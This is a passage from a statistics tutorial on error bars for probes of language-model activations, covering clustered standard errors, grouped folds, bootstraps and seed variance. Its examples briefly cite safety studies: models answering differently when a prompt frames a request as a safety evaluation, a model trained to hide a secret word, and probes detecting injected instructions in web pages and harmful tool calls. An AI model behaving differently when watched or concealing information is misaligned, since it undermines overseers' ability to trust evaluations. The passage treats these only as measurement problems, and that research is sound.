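The expected value of MS_W is σ_ε², and that of MS_B is σ_ε² + mσₐ², because an error rate averaged over m tokens still contains the whole document effect. Solving for σₐ² gives the estimate

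ρ̂ = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (m − 1)MS_W).

If the 200 document error rates have a standard deviation of 0.137, then MS_B is about 0.944 and MS_W about 0.144, so ρ̂ = 0.800/8.000 = 0.1. A quicker way to estimate the design effect is to compare that standard deviation with the one expected if all errors were independent, which is √(0.16/50) = 0.057. The squared ratio of 0.137 to 0.057 is about 5.9.

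The estimate of ρ is rough when there are few documents. If the effects are about normal, ρ̂ has a standard error of roughly 0.011 with 200 documents, which puts the design effect between 4.9 and 6.9. With 20 documents, the range is 2.6 to 9.2. An estimate that doesn't differ significantly from zero therefore doesn't justify returning to the naive formula, since even ρ = 0.02 would double the variance with 50 tokens per document.

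Small groups reduce the effective sample size much less. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a study of language models that check an agent's actions before they run, used this estimator on 31 cases from 17 tasks. The intraclass correlation reached 0.60 in one setting, but because there were fewer than two cases per task on average, the design effect was only 1.48 and the effective sample size was 21.

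When documents differ in length, the plain average length gives too small a design effect. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, uses the size-weighted average

Σmᵢ² / Σmᵢ,

because long documents contribute more pairs. If half of the 200 documents had 10 tokens and the other half 90, the plain average would still be 50 but the weighted one would be 82. The design effect would be 9.1 instead of 5.9. Anglin follows the survey literature in calling the plain average a reasonable approximation, which is true only if lengths are fairly similar. *More Rejective* uses a third average, which corrects the estimate of ρ for unequal groups but stays close to the plain one, and so it too understates the design effect when sizes vary a lot. Noonan's formula also assumes that length is unrelated to difficulty. If long documents are harder, the average over rows and the average over documents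 are different quantities, and the researcher has to decide which she wants.

The effective sample size depends on ρ, the correlation between test errors within a document. Activations from one document can be very similar without making ρ large. For example, they may all encode the document's topic, but if the topic doesn't push tokens across a part-of-speech probe's decision boundary, the probe's errors on different tokens can be almost independent. Even a weak similarity can cause a high ρ if it lies along the direction the probe uses to classify tokens.

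Noonan gives an example in which the correlation between two scores differs greatly from the correlation between whether each score exceeds a threshold. The first row's score is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second row's score is equally likely to be the same score or one minus that score. The two scores are uncorrelated. However, both exceed 0.9 with probability 0.05, compared with 0.01 if they were independent, so the correlation between whether each exceeds 0.9 is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.44.

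A real data set has no single effective sample size, because the correlation within documents depends on what is measured. Noonan scored 11,873 reading-comprehension questions about 1,204 paragraphs with a model that judges whether a question has an answer in the text. The intraclass correlation by paragraph was −0.003 for the scores but 0.064 for whether a score was in the top tenth, well above what randomly shuffled paragraphs produced. In another corpus, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for a cutoff at the median score and about 621 for a cutoff at the 95th percentile. The researcher therefore needs a new estimate of ρ for each probe and layer, and another after an erasure.

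### Leakage between folds

Clustering can also change the accuracy itself if the researcher assigns tokens to folds at random. Each probe is then trained on about 45 of a document's 50 tokens and tested on the other five. This allows leakage, because the probe can use what it learned about that document, which would not help with a new one. The running example avoids this by using grouped folds, which keep all of a document's tokens together.

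A linear probe on thousands of activations can often tell 200 documents apart by topic and style. If all tokens of a document have the same label, the probe only has to learn which documents were positive. If each document were given a random label, accuracy would be close to 0.50 with grouped folds but could be close to 1.00 with row-level folds, even though the labels reflect no concept.

Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, ran this kind of experiment with EEG recordings of brain activity. In a widely used data set, ten people each saw 72 images from six categories, 72 times per image. Researchers trained classifiers to identify an image's category from the recording, and most used random ten-fold cross-validation, so recordings of the same image were in both training and test data. Kilgallen and colleagues trained each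 model once and tested it on two sets, one with new recordings of the training images and one with recordings of other images. By this measure, the published models' accuracies had been overestimated by 4.46 to 7.42%. The models also decoded made-up categories to which images had been assigned arbitrarily.

The inflation varies between models, so it can change their ranking as well as their scores. The overestimate grew by 0.26% for every 1% of accuracy under the flawed procedure. Kilgallen and colleagues conclude that the reported progress over the original study appears to vanish with proper splits.

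*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a control experiment in which a probe had to distinguish two models fine-tuned on random splits of unrelated data. The probe should have found little difference, but its AUROC was close to 1.0. Many activation vectors were duplicates or near-duplicates, and random folds had put copies in both the training and test sets. Keeping each set of copies in one fold removed the leak.

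In other studies, grouping makes almost no difference. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into a language model's written reasoning and trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. They kept all rows from one question in the same fold. Ungrouped folds changed the accuracy by at most two percentage points. The study's design probably explains part of this. Different errors inserted into the same question could lead to different outcomes, so recognising the question wasn't enough to know the label. The full data set had only about three labelled continuations per question, and Jia and Mu reduced the activations from 10,752 dimensions to 128 before training.

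*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared ordinary and grouped folds for probes that detect corrupted problems in five models. The scores differed by at most 0.003 AUROC. For one model, the AUROC was 0.995 with ordinary folds and 0.996 with grouped ones. This is good evidence that those probes generalise to new problems. It is not much evidence about weaker probes, because leakage can barely raise a score this close to 1.

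Leakage can even lower the accuracy. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of examples with nearly identical text and opposite labels. After a random split, a test row often had its partner in the training data, and the probe tended to give it the partner's label. The accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance, compared with 0.56 when both members of a pair were kept on the same side of the split. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether rows from the same group tend to share a label, and its size depends on how easily the probe can identify the group. Both are hard to judge in advance, but grouped folds take almost no effort to set up.

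Row-level folds are sometimes appropriate. Anglin asks whether the classifier will be used on texts from people outside the sample. If it won't, it can legitimately learn the habits of the individuals in the sample. But a claim that a layer encodes a concept is about documents in general, so the probe should be tested on documents it wasn't trained on.

The researcher also has to choose what to group by. The paragraphs in Noonan's question data come from only 35 articles, so Noonan does not treat them as independent. Documents can also be dependent if they share an author, a template or a website. Merging them into larger groups prevents leakage but leaves fewer independent units, a tradeoff that *KinyaMed* explicitly accepts. If whole documents share a label, the researcher should also balance the labels across the grouped folds, as Kilgallen and colleagues recommend, so that an unusual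 mix of training labels doesn't bias a probe.

Grouping by a few known sources, such as news, fiction and code, measures something different from grouping by document, because each probe is tested on a kind of text it never trained on. The difference can be large, as an example from *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (Afendras and Markatou, 2016) shows. Three sources supply ten numbers each, with variance 1 and means of −c, 0 and c, and the prediction is the average of the training data. Holding out one source at a time gives an expected squared error of 1.05 + 1.5c². For a new number from the same mixture of sources, predicted from all 30, the expected squared error is about 1.03 + 0.67c². With c = 1, these are 2.55 and 1.70. Someone who wants the accuracy on new documents of the same kinds should group by document and include every source in every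 fold.

### How the folds affect the spread of their scores

Grouped folds prevent leakage, but they don't correct the naive standard error computed from individual rows. The formula √(μ̂(1 − μ̂)/n) doesn't include the folds, so it still gives 0.004. A standard error computed from the fold scores, however, depends on how the researcher made the folds.

Take row-level folds first, and suppose that a row's test error doesn't depend on which probe classifies it. The researcher then has a fixed list of n errors, with sample variance s², and deals them at random into K folds of b rows. The average of b numbers drawn without replacement varies around the overall average with variance

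(s²/b)(1 − b/n) = (s²/b)(K − 1)/K.

S² is the sum of K such squared deviations divided by K − 1, so its expected value is s²/b. The estimated variance of the overall score, S²/K, is therefore s²/n on average, which is the naive variance. The derivation doesn't depend on which document each row came from, so the result is the same for any ρ.

A hard document has about five tokens in each of the ten folds, so it lowers all ten scores by a similar amount. As before, S² misses this shared movement, and S²/K falls short of the true variance by γ. Here γ is positive because rows in different folds sometimes come from the same document:

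γ = ρσ²(m − 1)/(n − 1) ≈ 0.000078.

The true variance is 0.000094, so the spread of the fold scores misses more than four fifths of it.

Grouped folds share no documents, so a hard document lowers only one fold's score. Each score has variance (σ²/b)(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which includes the full design effect. If we ignore the overlap in training data, the scores are independent and S²/K is an unbiased estimate of the variance of their mean.

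| | Row-level folds | Grouped folds |
|---|---|---|
| Typical standard deviation of the ten fold scores | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Standard error from the fold scores | 0.0040 | 0.0097 |
| Standard error from individual rows | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| True standard error | 0.0097 | 0.0097 |

Row-level folds produce ten very similar scores, which can make the estimate look precise. The corrected resampled t-test would raise their standard error only from 0.0040 to 0.0058, because it accounts for overlapping splits but not for clustered rows.

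The fold probes also share training documents, so S²/K can still be too small with grouped folds. It is also a noisy estimate because it uses only ten scores. If the scores are roughly normal, the standard error computed from them will typically be off by about 24%. A standard error based on the 200 document error rates would typically be off by about 5%.

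## Clustered standard errors and the clustered bootstrap

To compute a standard error from whole documents, the researcher adds up the errors in each document and measures how much these totals vary. The totals vary more if errors within a document tend to occur together, so the method doesn't require an estimate of ρ or any assumption about which tokens in a document resemble each other. The clustered standard error measures this variation with a formula, and the clustered bootstrap measures it by resampling documents.

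### The clustered standard error

A residual is a row's test error minus the overall error rate μ̂. Let Rᵢ be the sum of the residuals in document i. The clustered standard error is the square root of

(1/n²) Σ Rᵢ².

Suppose a probe classifies five tokens from each of four documents and gets 5, 5, 4 and 2 of them right. Its accuracy is 16/20 = 0.80, so the average document has one error. The documents have 0, 0, 1 and 3 errors, so their residuals sum to −1, −1, 0 and 2. The squares of these sums total 6, so the clustered standard error is √(6/20²) = 0.122. The naive standard error is √(0.16/20) = 0.089.

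This estimate is slightly too small on average, because the researcher calculates μ̂ from the same four documents. The usual correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of documents. Here the correction raises the standard error to √(0.015 × 4/3) = 0.141. With 200 documents, it would raise the standard error by a quarter of a percent.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for language-model benchmarks, where several questions often concern the same passage. Miller starts from the naive variance and adds the products of residuals for different questions in the same group:

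SE² = SE²_naive + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄),

where s_{i,c} is the score on question i of group c and s̄ is the average score. In the example with four documents, the products add 0.007 to a naive variance of 0.0084, for a standard error of 0.124. This differs from 0.122 only because Miller's naive variance has n − 1 in the denominator where the first formula has n. The added term can be negative, so clustering can also make a standard error smaller.

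Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM, maths problems in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

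Clustering hardly matters for RACE-H, which has only about three questions per passage. For MGSM, the ratio corresponds to a design effect of 3.5 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. Miller concludes that the published intervals for Meta's Llama 3 models on reading comprehension are probably too narrow and advises researchers to report the number of groups next to the number of questions.

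To compare two probes, the researcher applies the same formula to the difference between their test errors on each row. The two erasure methods left accuracies of 0.512 and 0.530. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.089 across the 200 documents, its standard error is 0.0063 and the 95% interval runs from 0.006 to 0.030. A difference of this size and spread was not significant under the corrected resampled t-test, which also allows for dependence between splits.

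### Documents as the unit of a confidence interval

When all documents have m tokens, Rᵢ is m times the gap between the document's error rate and μ̂. The m cancels from the formula. With the G/(G − 1) correction, the clustered standard error becomes

(standard deviation of the document error rates) / √D.

In the running example, this is 0.137/√200 ≈ 0.0097, the same value the design effect gave. The researcher can therefore treat each document as a single example whose loss is its error rate. If she uses grouped folds, the interval of Bayle and colleagues then applies to 200 independent losses between 0 and 1.

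Their stability condition now concerns the replacement of a whole document. This changes 50 of the 9,000 training rows at once, so for a logistic probe with an L2 penalty the earlier limit of 2B²/(λn1) on the change in raw output becomes

2B²/(180λ).

The guarantee of stability depends on the number of training documents rather than the number of training rows, so a probe trained on 9,000 tokens from 180 documents has no better guarantee than one trained on 180 independent rows.

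The accuracy of 0.512 after erasure needs its own standard error, since ρ may have changed. Suppose the accuracies of the 200 documents now have a standard deviation of 0.10, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.02. The standard error is then 0.0071, and the 95% interval runs from 0.498 to 0.526. This interval includes 0.50, which the naive interval excluded. It may still be too narrow, because the clustered formula ignores covariance between documents in different folds, which can be large enough to matter when probes have nothing to learn. This is one reason to test an erasure with permutations that refit the probe.

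### Resampling documents with the predictions fixed

The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population and draws new samples from it. In the clustered version, the researcher draws whole documents:

1. Run cross-validation once with grouped folds, and store the document identifier, label and prediction for every row.
2. Draw 200 document identifiers at random with replacement. On average, about 37% of the documents do not appear in the draw, and others appear two or more times.
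3. Collect all the rows of each drawn document, repeating them if the document appears more than once.
4. Recompute the score on these rows.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores are the ends of the 95% interval.

This requires no new training, so it takes seconds. Drawing individual rows in step 2 would reproduce the naive standard error.

With four documents, we can list all 4⁴ = 256 possible draws. Their accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.122, which is exactly the clustered standard error without the G/(G − 1) correction. The percentile interval runs from 0.55 to 1.00.

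For accuracy, the bootstrap adds little to the standard error formula. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for an average score unless the sampling scheme is complicated. The bootstrap is more useful for scores whose standard errors have no simple formula, such as AUROC or balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in the two classes), because the researcher only has to recompute the score in each draw.

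### When there are few documents

The percentile interval is too narrow with few documents because it lacks the G/(G − 1) correction and ignores the error in estimating the spread from so few values. A t interval corrects for both problems. With four documents, the critical value for three degrees of freedom is 3.18 rather than 1.96, so the interval is 0.80 ± 3.18 × 0.141. It runs from 0.35 to above 1, which hardly constrains the accuracy.

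The table shows the size of the problem for documents of equal length with normally distributed error rates.

| Documents | 95% critical value of t | Percentile width ÷ t width | Coverage of the percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.63 | 85% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.82 | 90% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.91 | 93% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 0.97 | 94% |
| 200 | 1.97 | 0.99 | 95% |

Coverage can be worse when the accuracy is close to 1. Most documents then have no errors and a few have many, so the error rates are far from normally distributed. If the sample misses the difficult documents, neither interval can correct for their absence.

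Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, had this problem with 20 groups. They studied how a language model's answers change when the prompt describes the request as part of a safety evaluation, and whether this change differs before and after fine-tuning. The groups were 20 requests with 84 responses each, 1,680 in all. They fitted a logistic regression with clustered standard errors. As a check, they resampled the requests 1,000 times and refitted the regression each time. For each resample, they took the distance between the new coefficient and the original one and divided it by the new standard error. The bootstrap p-value is the share of resamples in which the result was at least as large as the original test statistic.

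The two methods nearly agreed for refusals, with p = 0.050 from the ordinary test and p = 0.062 from the bootstrap. For harmful answers, the ordinary test gave p = 0.025 and the bootstrap gave p = 0.18.

The ordinary p-values come from a normal distribution. With a t distribution and 19 degrees of freedom, they would be about 0.065 for refusals and 0.037 for harmful answers, which explains the gap for refusals but not the one for harmful answers. Harmful answers were rare, and a single request produced 29 of the fine-tuned model's 48. About 36% of resamples leave that request out. Burnat and Davidson attribute the gap to resamples with almost no harmful answers, in which the standard error becomes unstable. They keep 0.025 as their main result, noting that the coefficient kept its sign in 99.5% of the resamples. But this percentage has the same weakness as a percentile interval, which is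 too narrow with 20 groups. The evidence for an effect on harmful answers is probably weaker than p = 0.025 suggests.

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed another remedy in 2008, the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every document in every resample. To test whether the accuracy is a₀, the researcher subtracts a₀ from each document's accuracy and computes the clustered t statistic from these deviations. She then flips the sign of each document's deviation with probability one half and recomputes t. The p-value is the share of sign patterns that give a t at least as far from zero as the original.

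In the example with four documents, suppose she tests the null hypothesis that the accuracy is 0.50. The deviations are 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. Of the 16 sign patterns, four give a t at least as extreme as the observed one, so p = 0.25. The smallest p-value that four documents can produce is 2/16 = 0.125. She needs at least six documents to get a p-value below 0.05, and with exactly six they must all deviate in the same direction.

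The method works best when deviations are about equally likely to be positive or negative under the hypothesis. This is plausible for an erased concept with balanced labels, where accuracy on a document should be above 0.50 about as often as below it. It is less plausible when testing whether accuracy is 0.98, because accuracy on a document can be at most 0.02 above that value.

### Documents of unequal length

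If documents differ in length, a researcher can give equal weight to every row or to every document. Suppose that 100 documents have 10 tokens and 100 have 90, and that the probe classifies 90% of tokens correctly in the short documents and 78% in the long ones. The row-weighted accuracy is 0.792, and the document-weighted accuracy, which describes the average document, is 0.84. A monitor that checks every token of a deployed model will have an accuracy closer to the row-weighted figure.

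Row-weighted and document-weighted accuracy need separate standard errors. The formula with Rᵢ still works for row-weighted accuracy, because a long document has more residuals to add up. For document-weighted accuracy, the standard error is the standard deviation of the document accuracies divided by √D. If document accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.15 among the short documents and 0.13 among the long ones, the standard errors are about 0.012 and 0.011.

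The long documents contribute about 98% of the row-weighted variance, so the short ones hardly count. A common measure of this imbalance is

(Σmᵢ)² / Σmᵢ²,

which is about 122 in this case. The 200 documents carry the same weight as 122 documents of equal length. If the researcher has 20 documents and two of them supply most of the tokens, a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom is therefore too optimistic.

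The number of rows varies between bootstrap resamples, so for the row-weighted accuracy she divides the number of correct rows by the number of rows in that resample, not by the original n. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) use this kind of weighting in *PRISM*. They edited the activations of language models to change how often the models propose harmful tool calls, which are requests to run an outside program. Their main tests had 800 responses per condition, from 40 scenarios in 19 families of related scenarios. They resampled the families, and they note that larger families count for more in each estimate. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) weights some results by row and others by test question, and states which weighting each uses, as probing studies could easily do too.

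### Templates crossed with entities

Researchers often build probing data by inserting many entities into many templates, such as "The capital of X is Y". Two rows can then be related because they share a template or an entity. The only way to keep all related rows in the same group is to put every row in one group.

Suppose that 40 templates and 50 entities make 2,000 rows, that the accuracy is 0.80, and that template and entity each account for 5% of the variance of the test errors. The true variance of the accuracy is

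0.008/40 + 0.008/50 + 0.144/2,000 = 0.000432.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rows treated as independent | 0.009 |
| Clustered by entity only | 0.015 |
| Clustered by template only | 0.016 |
| Templates and entities resampled together | 0.024 |
| True value | 0.021 |

Clustering by template misses the variation between entities. Every template contains the same 50 entities, so an unusually easy set of entities raises the accuracy on all templates equally and doesn't show up in the differences between them. Adding the variance clustered by template to the variance clustered by entity, then subtracting the naive variance, gives a standard error of 0.021, close to the true value.

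Art Owen described the bootstrap for crossed groups in 2007 and called it the pigeonhole bootstrap. The researcher draws 40 templates and 50 entities with replacement and keeps every row whose template and entity were both drawn. If a template appears twice and an entity three times, their row appears six times. The method is somewhat conservative because it counts the remaining noise three times, though it gets the template and entity terms about right. The noise is overcounted because a row's weight is the product of two random counts. Each count has an average square of about 2, so the product has an average square of about 4 and a variance of about 3. The overcounting matters little when the noise term is small, as it is when both groups are large and their effects are strong.

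Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, applied Owen's method to 6,000 samples from a test of an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracle had to name a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. The samples combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts and 3 questions to the oracle. Torrielli and colleagues compared methods for estimating how likely the oracle's answer was to be right. The ranking of any two methods was the same in at least 99.8% of resamples when they resampled only the secret words, and in at least 98.0% when they resampled words, prompts and questions together.

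The ranking is therefore robust, but mainly because the gaps between the methods were large. The comparison that held in 98.1% of the joint resamples was between AUROCs of about 0.94 and 0.84. A ranking based on a smaller gap could easily reverse under joint resampling. The study also used only three questions, so it provides little information about how the methods would perform on differently worded ones.

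In Ding's data, changing the resampled group made a 95% interval about three times as wide. Fifty-three graduate students ran overlapping sets of test questions through language models, and Ding measured whether a model is more often right when its repeated answers agree. For GPT-4.1 mini on competition maths, the correlation in one condition was 0.59. The interval ran from 0.53 to 0.65 when Ding resampled test questions, and from 0.37 to 0.75 when Ding resampled students and then questions within each student. The second interval still treats a question as new for each student who ran it, so neither interval fully accounts for variation across both students and questions. Both intervals exclude zero, which supports the claim that the correlation is positive but not precise claims about its size.

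Crossed groups also make the folds harder to construct. If the claim is about new templates and new entities, a test row should share neither with the training data. The researcher has to drop rows that combine a training template with a test entity, or the reverse. With five folds of templates and five of entities, a probe trains on only 64% of the rows.

### AUROC and resamples without both classes

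AUROC compares positive rows with negative ones, so it doesn't exist for a resample that contains only one class. Balanced accuracy has the same problem. If only k of D documents contain a positive row, the probability that a resample misses all of them is

(1 − k/D)^D ≈ e⁻ᵏ.

This is about 37% for one document, 14% for two and 5% for three.

Bonás and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model was about to propose a harmful call. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the validation data had 2,560 responses from 11 scenario families. Only two responses were harmful, both from the same family. Of 10,000 resamples of the families, 3,491 had no harmful responses, close to the expected share of (10/11)¹¹ ≈ 35%. Bonás and colleagues excluded these resamples when computing the interval and reported how many there were.

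Leaving them out doesn't make the interval trustworthy. The probe's balanced accuracy of 96.9% and accuracy of 93.8% imply that it classified both harmful responses correctly. Every remaining resample contains that family, so each gives 100% accuracy on harmful responses. The interval therefore reflects only variation in the harmless responses, although the probe's accuracy on harmful ones is far less certain. Bonás and colleagues acknowledge that even a narrow interval is limited evidence. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because it adds no new families.

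If each document has a single label, drawing positive and negative documents separately, in fixed numbers, avoids the undefined scores. But with only one positive document, every resample would still contain the same positive rows. The researcher needs more positive documents, and until she gets them, she should report how many she has.

Pooling scores across folds causes a different problem. Each fold has its own probe, and a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Suppose the activations contain nothing useful and each probe gives every row a score equal to the share of positive rows in its training data. There are two folds of 20 rows each. Fold A has 12 positive rows and 8 negative ones, and fold B has 8 positive rows and 12 negative ones. The probe for fold A trained on fold B, so it gives every row 0.4. The probe for fold B trained on fold A, so it gives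 every row 0.6.

Within each fold all scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.50. Now pool the folds and compare all 400 pairs of a positive and a negative row. The positive row has the higher score in 64 pairs and the lower one in 144, and the other 192 are ties. With ties counted as half, the pooled AUROC is

(64 + 96)/400 = 0.40.

A bootstrap of the pooled scores would put an interval around 0.40 without revealing the mistake. After an erasure, the same bias could cancel out a weak remaining signal. Calculating an AUROC within each fold and averaging the results, with more weight on folds that have more positive-negative pairs, solves the problem. Accuracy would also be 0.40 in this example, because each probe predicts the label that is rarer in its test fold. Balancing the labels across folds removes the bias from both scores.

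### Refitting the probe in each resample

A fixed-probe interval comes from resampling the test data while keeping the same trained probe, so it omits the variation that would come from training on other documents. Resampling stored cross-validation predictions also omits this variation, even though the predictions come from ten different probes.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to recognise when an attacker has placed instructions in the web pages that a computer-using agent reads. They divided 80 recorded tasks, called trajectories, into 48 for training, 12 for validation and 20 for testing. They then resampled the 20 test trajectories 1,000 times, keeping the probe's predictions fixed. They write that their intervals reflect only variation between test trajectories, and not variation from the data split, training or choice of attack templates.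 They consider this omission important with so few test trajectories, particularly for comparisons whose intervals include 0.5. Bonás and colleagues also keep the probe's predictions fixed, and add that their intervals ignore the choice of the best layer among more than 30.

How much a fixed probe hides depends on how stable it is. With one train/test split, the test documents are independent of the training documents, so the two variances add. Suppose that the clustered standard error is 0.0097 and that the true accuracies of probes trained on different samples have a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard error for the expected accuracy of the procedure is then

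√(0.0097² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014,

and the fixed-probe interval is about 30% too narrow.

Training variation could be large in *Intention Collapse*, where Vera (2026) trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer would be correct. Each combination of model and benchmark had 200 questions, with 120 for training and 40 for testing, and each probe had tens of thousands of input features. Several probes did much better on the training questions than on the test questions. Such a probe could change considerably if trained on a different set of 120 questions, and resampling the 40 test questions wouldn't measure that variation. Test variation alone is large, since an AUROC at chance has a standard error of about 0.09 with 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers.

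The researcher can include training variation by retraining the probes in every resample. Each time, she draws 200 documents with replacement, assigns them to ten folds, trains ten new probes and computes the cross-validated accuracy. A thousand resamples require 10,000 probes, which is practical for small linear probes on stored activations.

All copies of a document must go into the same fold. If the researcher assigned copies to folds at random, about 59% of the test rows would come from a document with another copy in the training data, and this leakage would inflate the accuracy. Some software gives each copy a new identifier, as Burnat and Davidson did. The new identifiers are correct for computing a clustered standard error within a resample, where two copies should count as two groups, but the researcher needs the original identifiers to assign folds.

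On average, a resample also contains only about 127 of the 200 documents, so each probe trains on about 114 different documents instead of 180. If accuracy is still rising with more data, the refitted accuracies will be too low on average, and so will both ends of a percentile interval. A simple alternative is to build the interval around the original accuracy, using only the standard deviation of the refitted accuracies. This standard deviation may be somewhat too large, since probes usually vary more when they train on fewer documents.

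If the researcher uses the same random seed in every resample, the interval leaves out seed variance. Using a new seed for each refit includes that variance, but the researcher can't tell from the total spread how much comes from the seeds and how much from the documents.

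## Variation between random seeds

When a researcher refits the probes with a new seed in every bootstrap resample, both the seeds and the documents contribute to the spread in accuracy. To measure seed variance alone, she keeps the documents fixed, repeats the whole cross-validation with several seeds and computes the variance of the accuracies. This variance reflects only the randomness in her procedure, so a probe can get almost the same accuracy with every seed and still do several points worse on new documents.

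### Where the randomness enters

A seed determines which documents go in each fold, the probe's starting weights and the order of the training rows. The order can affect the result because most software adjusts the weights after each small batch of rows. Many researchers also use early stopping, which ends training when the score on a set of validation rows no longer improves, so small differences between runs can change the number of training steps. Some operations on graphics processors add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so even two runs with the same seed may differ slightly.

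The seed may also determine which rows the researcher uses. Suppose the 200 documents have 500 tokens each and she picks 50 at random from each. If the tokens of a document are interchangeable and we ignore the effect on training, picking a new set would change the accuracy with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.144/10,000) ≈ 0.0036,

where 0.144 is the variance of test errors within documents and 0.9 is the share of tokens she left out. She shouldn't add this to the clustered standard error, which already includes it, because the choice of tokens affects each document's error rate.

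### Logistic probes and multilayer probes

A logistic probe with an L2 penalty has a single best set of weights. As before, the penalty λ makes the training objective F curve upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, so any two weight vectors u and v satisfy

F((u + v)/2) ≤ (F(u) + F(v))/2 − (λ/8)‖u − v‖².

A strictly convex training loss has at most one minimum, because the midpoint between two different minima would have an even lower loss. Training that runs to convergence therefore ends at the same weights whatever the initial weights and batch order. Five initialisations give the same accuracy, so an error bar computed from them is zero.

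Training usually stops slightly before the minimum. If it stops when the slope of F is at most g, the weights are within g/λ of the best ones. For activation vectors of length at most B, the raw outputs of two runs differ by at most 2gB/λ. With λ = 0.01, B = 64 and g = 10⁻⁶, this bound is about 0.013, so only rows very close to the decision boundary can change predicted label. Early stopping typically leaves a much larger slope, so two linear probes trained with it can differ noticeably.

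Without a penalty, a probe that can separate the training rows perfectly has no best weights, because scaling up the separating weights always lowers the loss. Plain gradient descent also changes the weights only within the span of the training activations. With 4,096 activations per row and 900 training rows, the weights keep their random initial values along at least 3,196 directions, which adds noise to the outputs for new rows. Starting the weights at zero removes this noise.

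Multilayer probes don't have a single best solution, so the initial weights and batch order determine which solution training reaches. Some solutions differ only in the order of their hidden units and make the same predictions, but others make different mistakes on new rows. Setting all the initial weights to zero doesn't help, because the hidden units would stay identical.

A converged logistic probe can still have seed variance from the fold assignment. Changing only the initialisation would miss it.

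### The variance of an average over seeds

Suppose the researcher runs the cross-validation with S seeds on the same documents and averages the accuracies. Let V_seed be the variance between seeds on one data set, averaged over data sets. Let V_data be the variance between data sets that would remain if she could average over every possible seed. The seeds are independent once the documents are fixed, so the average of S runs has variance

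V_data + V_seed/S.

More seeds reduce only the second term, because all the runs share the same documents.

In the running example, the clustered standard error of 0.0097 supplies V_data, apart from the variation due to training documents. Suppose that the accuracies from five seeds have a standard deviation of 0.006. An error bar from the seeds alone is 0.006/√5 ≈ 0.0027. The combined standard error is

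√(0.0097² + 0.006²/5) ≈ 0.0101.

The table shows what happens with other numbers of seeds. It treats the seed standard deviation as known and the accuracies as normally distributed.

| Seeds | Standard error from seeds alone | Combined standard error | Coverage of a 95% interval from seeds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0060 | 0.0114 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.0027 | 0.0101 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.0013 | 0.0098 | 21% |
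| 100 | 0.0006 | 0.0097 | 10% |

Each added seed narrows the interval computed from seeds alone but hardly makes the estimate more precise, so the interval understates the uncertainty more. After about five seeds, further computation would be better used on activations from new documents.

The choice of error bar can decide whether an erasure seems to have failed. Suppose that five seeds give an average accuracy of 0.512 after erasure, again with a standard deviation of 0.006. This average is 4.5 standard errors above 0.50 if the standard error reflects only variation between seeds. Combining that standard error with the clustered standard error of 0.0071 for the erased activations gives 0.0076, and a 95% interval of 0.497 to 0.527, which includes 0.50.

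Five seeds give only a rough estimate of the seed variance. If the accuracies are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.006 is compatible with a true value from 0.0036 to 0.017. Even at the upper end, the combined standard error before erasure would be 0.0124, so the documents would still contribute more than half of the variance.

The combined formula also counts some variation twice. Two probes can be equally accurate on new documents but misclassify different rows, and a clustered standard error from one seed already includes the resulting differences between documents. Averaging each row's test error over the seeds before computing the clustered standard error removes most of the overlap. A row that three of the five probes misclassify then counts as 0.6. Adding V_seed/5 to the square of this standard error still overstates the total variance slightly, by a few percent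 in the example.

Each run should also change as many random choices as possible. Suppose that the seed variance of 0.000036 consists of 0.000025 from the fold assignment and 0.000011 from initialisation and batch order. A researcher who uses the same folds in all five runs sees a standard deviation of only 0.0033 and calculates a combined standard error of 0.0098. The true standard error is 0.0110, because averaging these runs doesn't reduce the variance from the folds. If she also changes the folds between runs, the true standard error falls to 0.0101 and she can estimate it correctly without extra runs.

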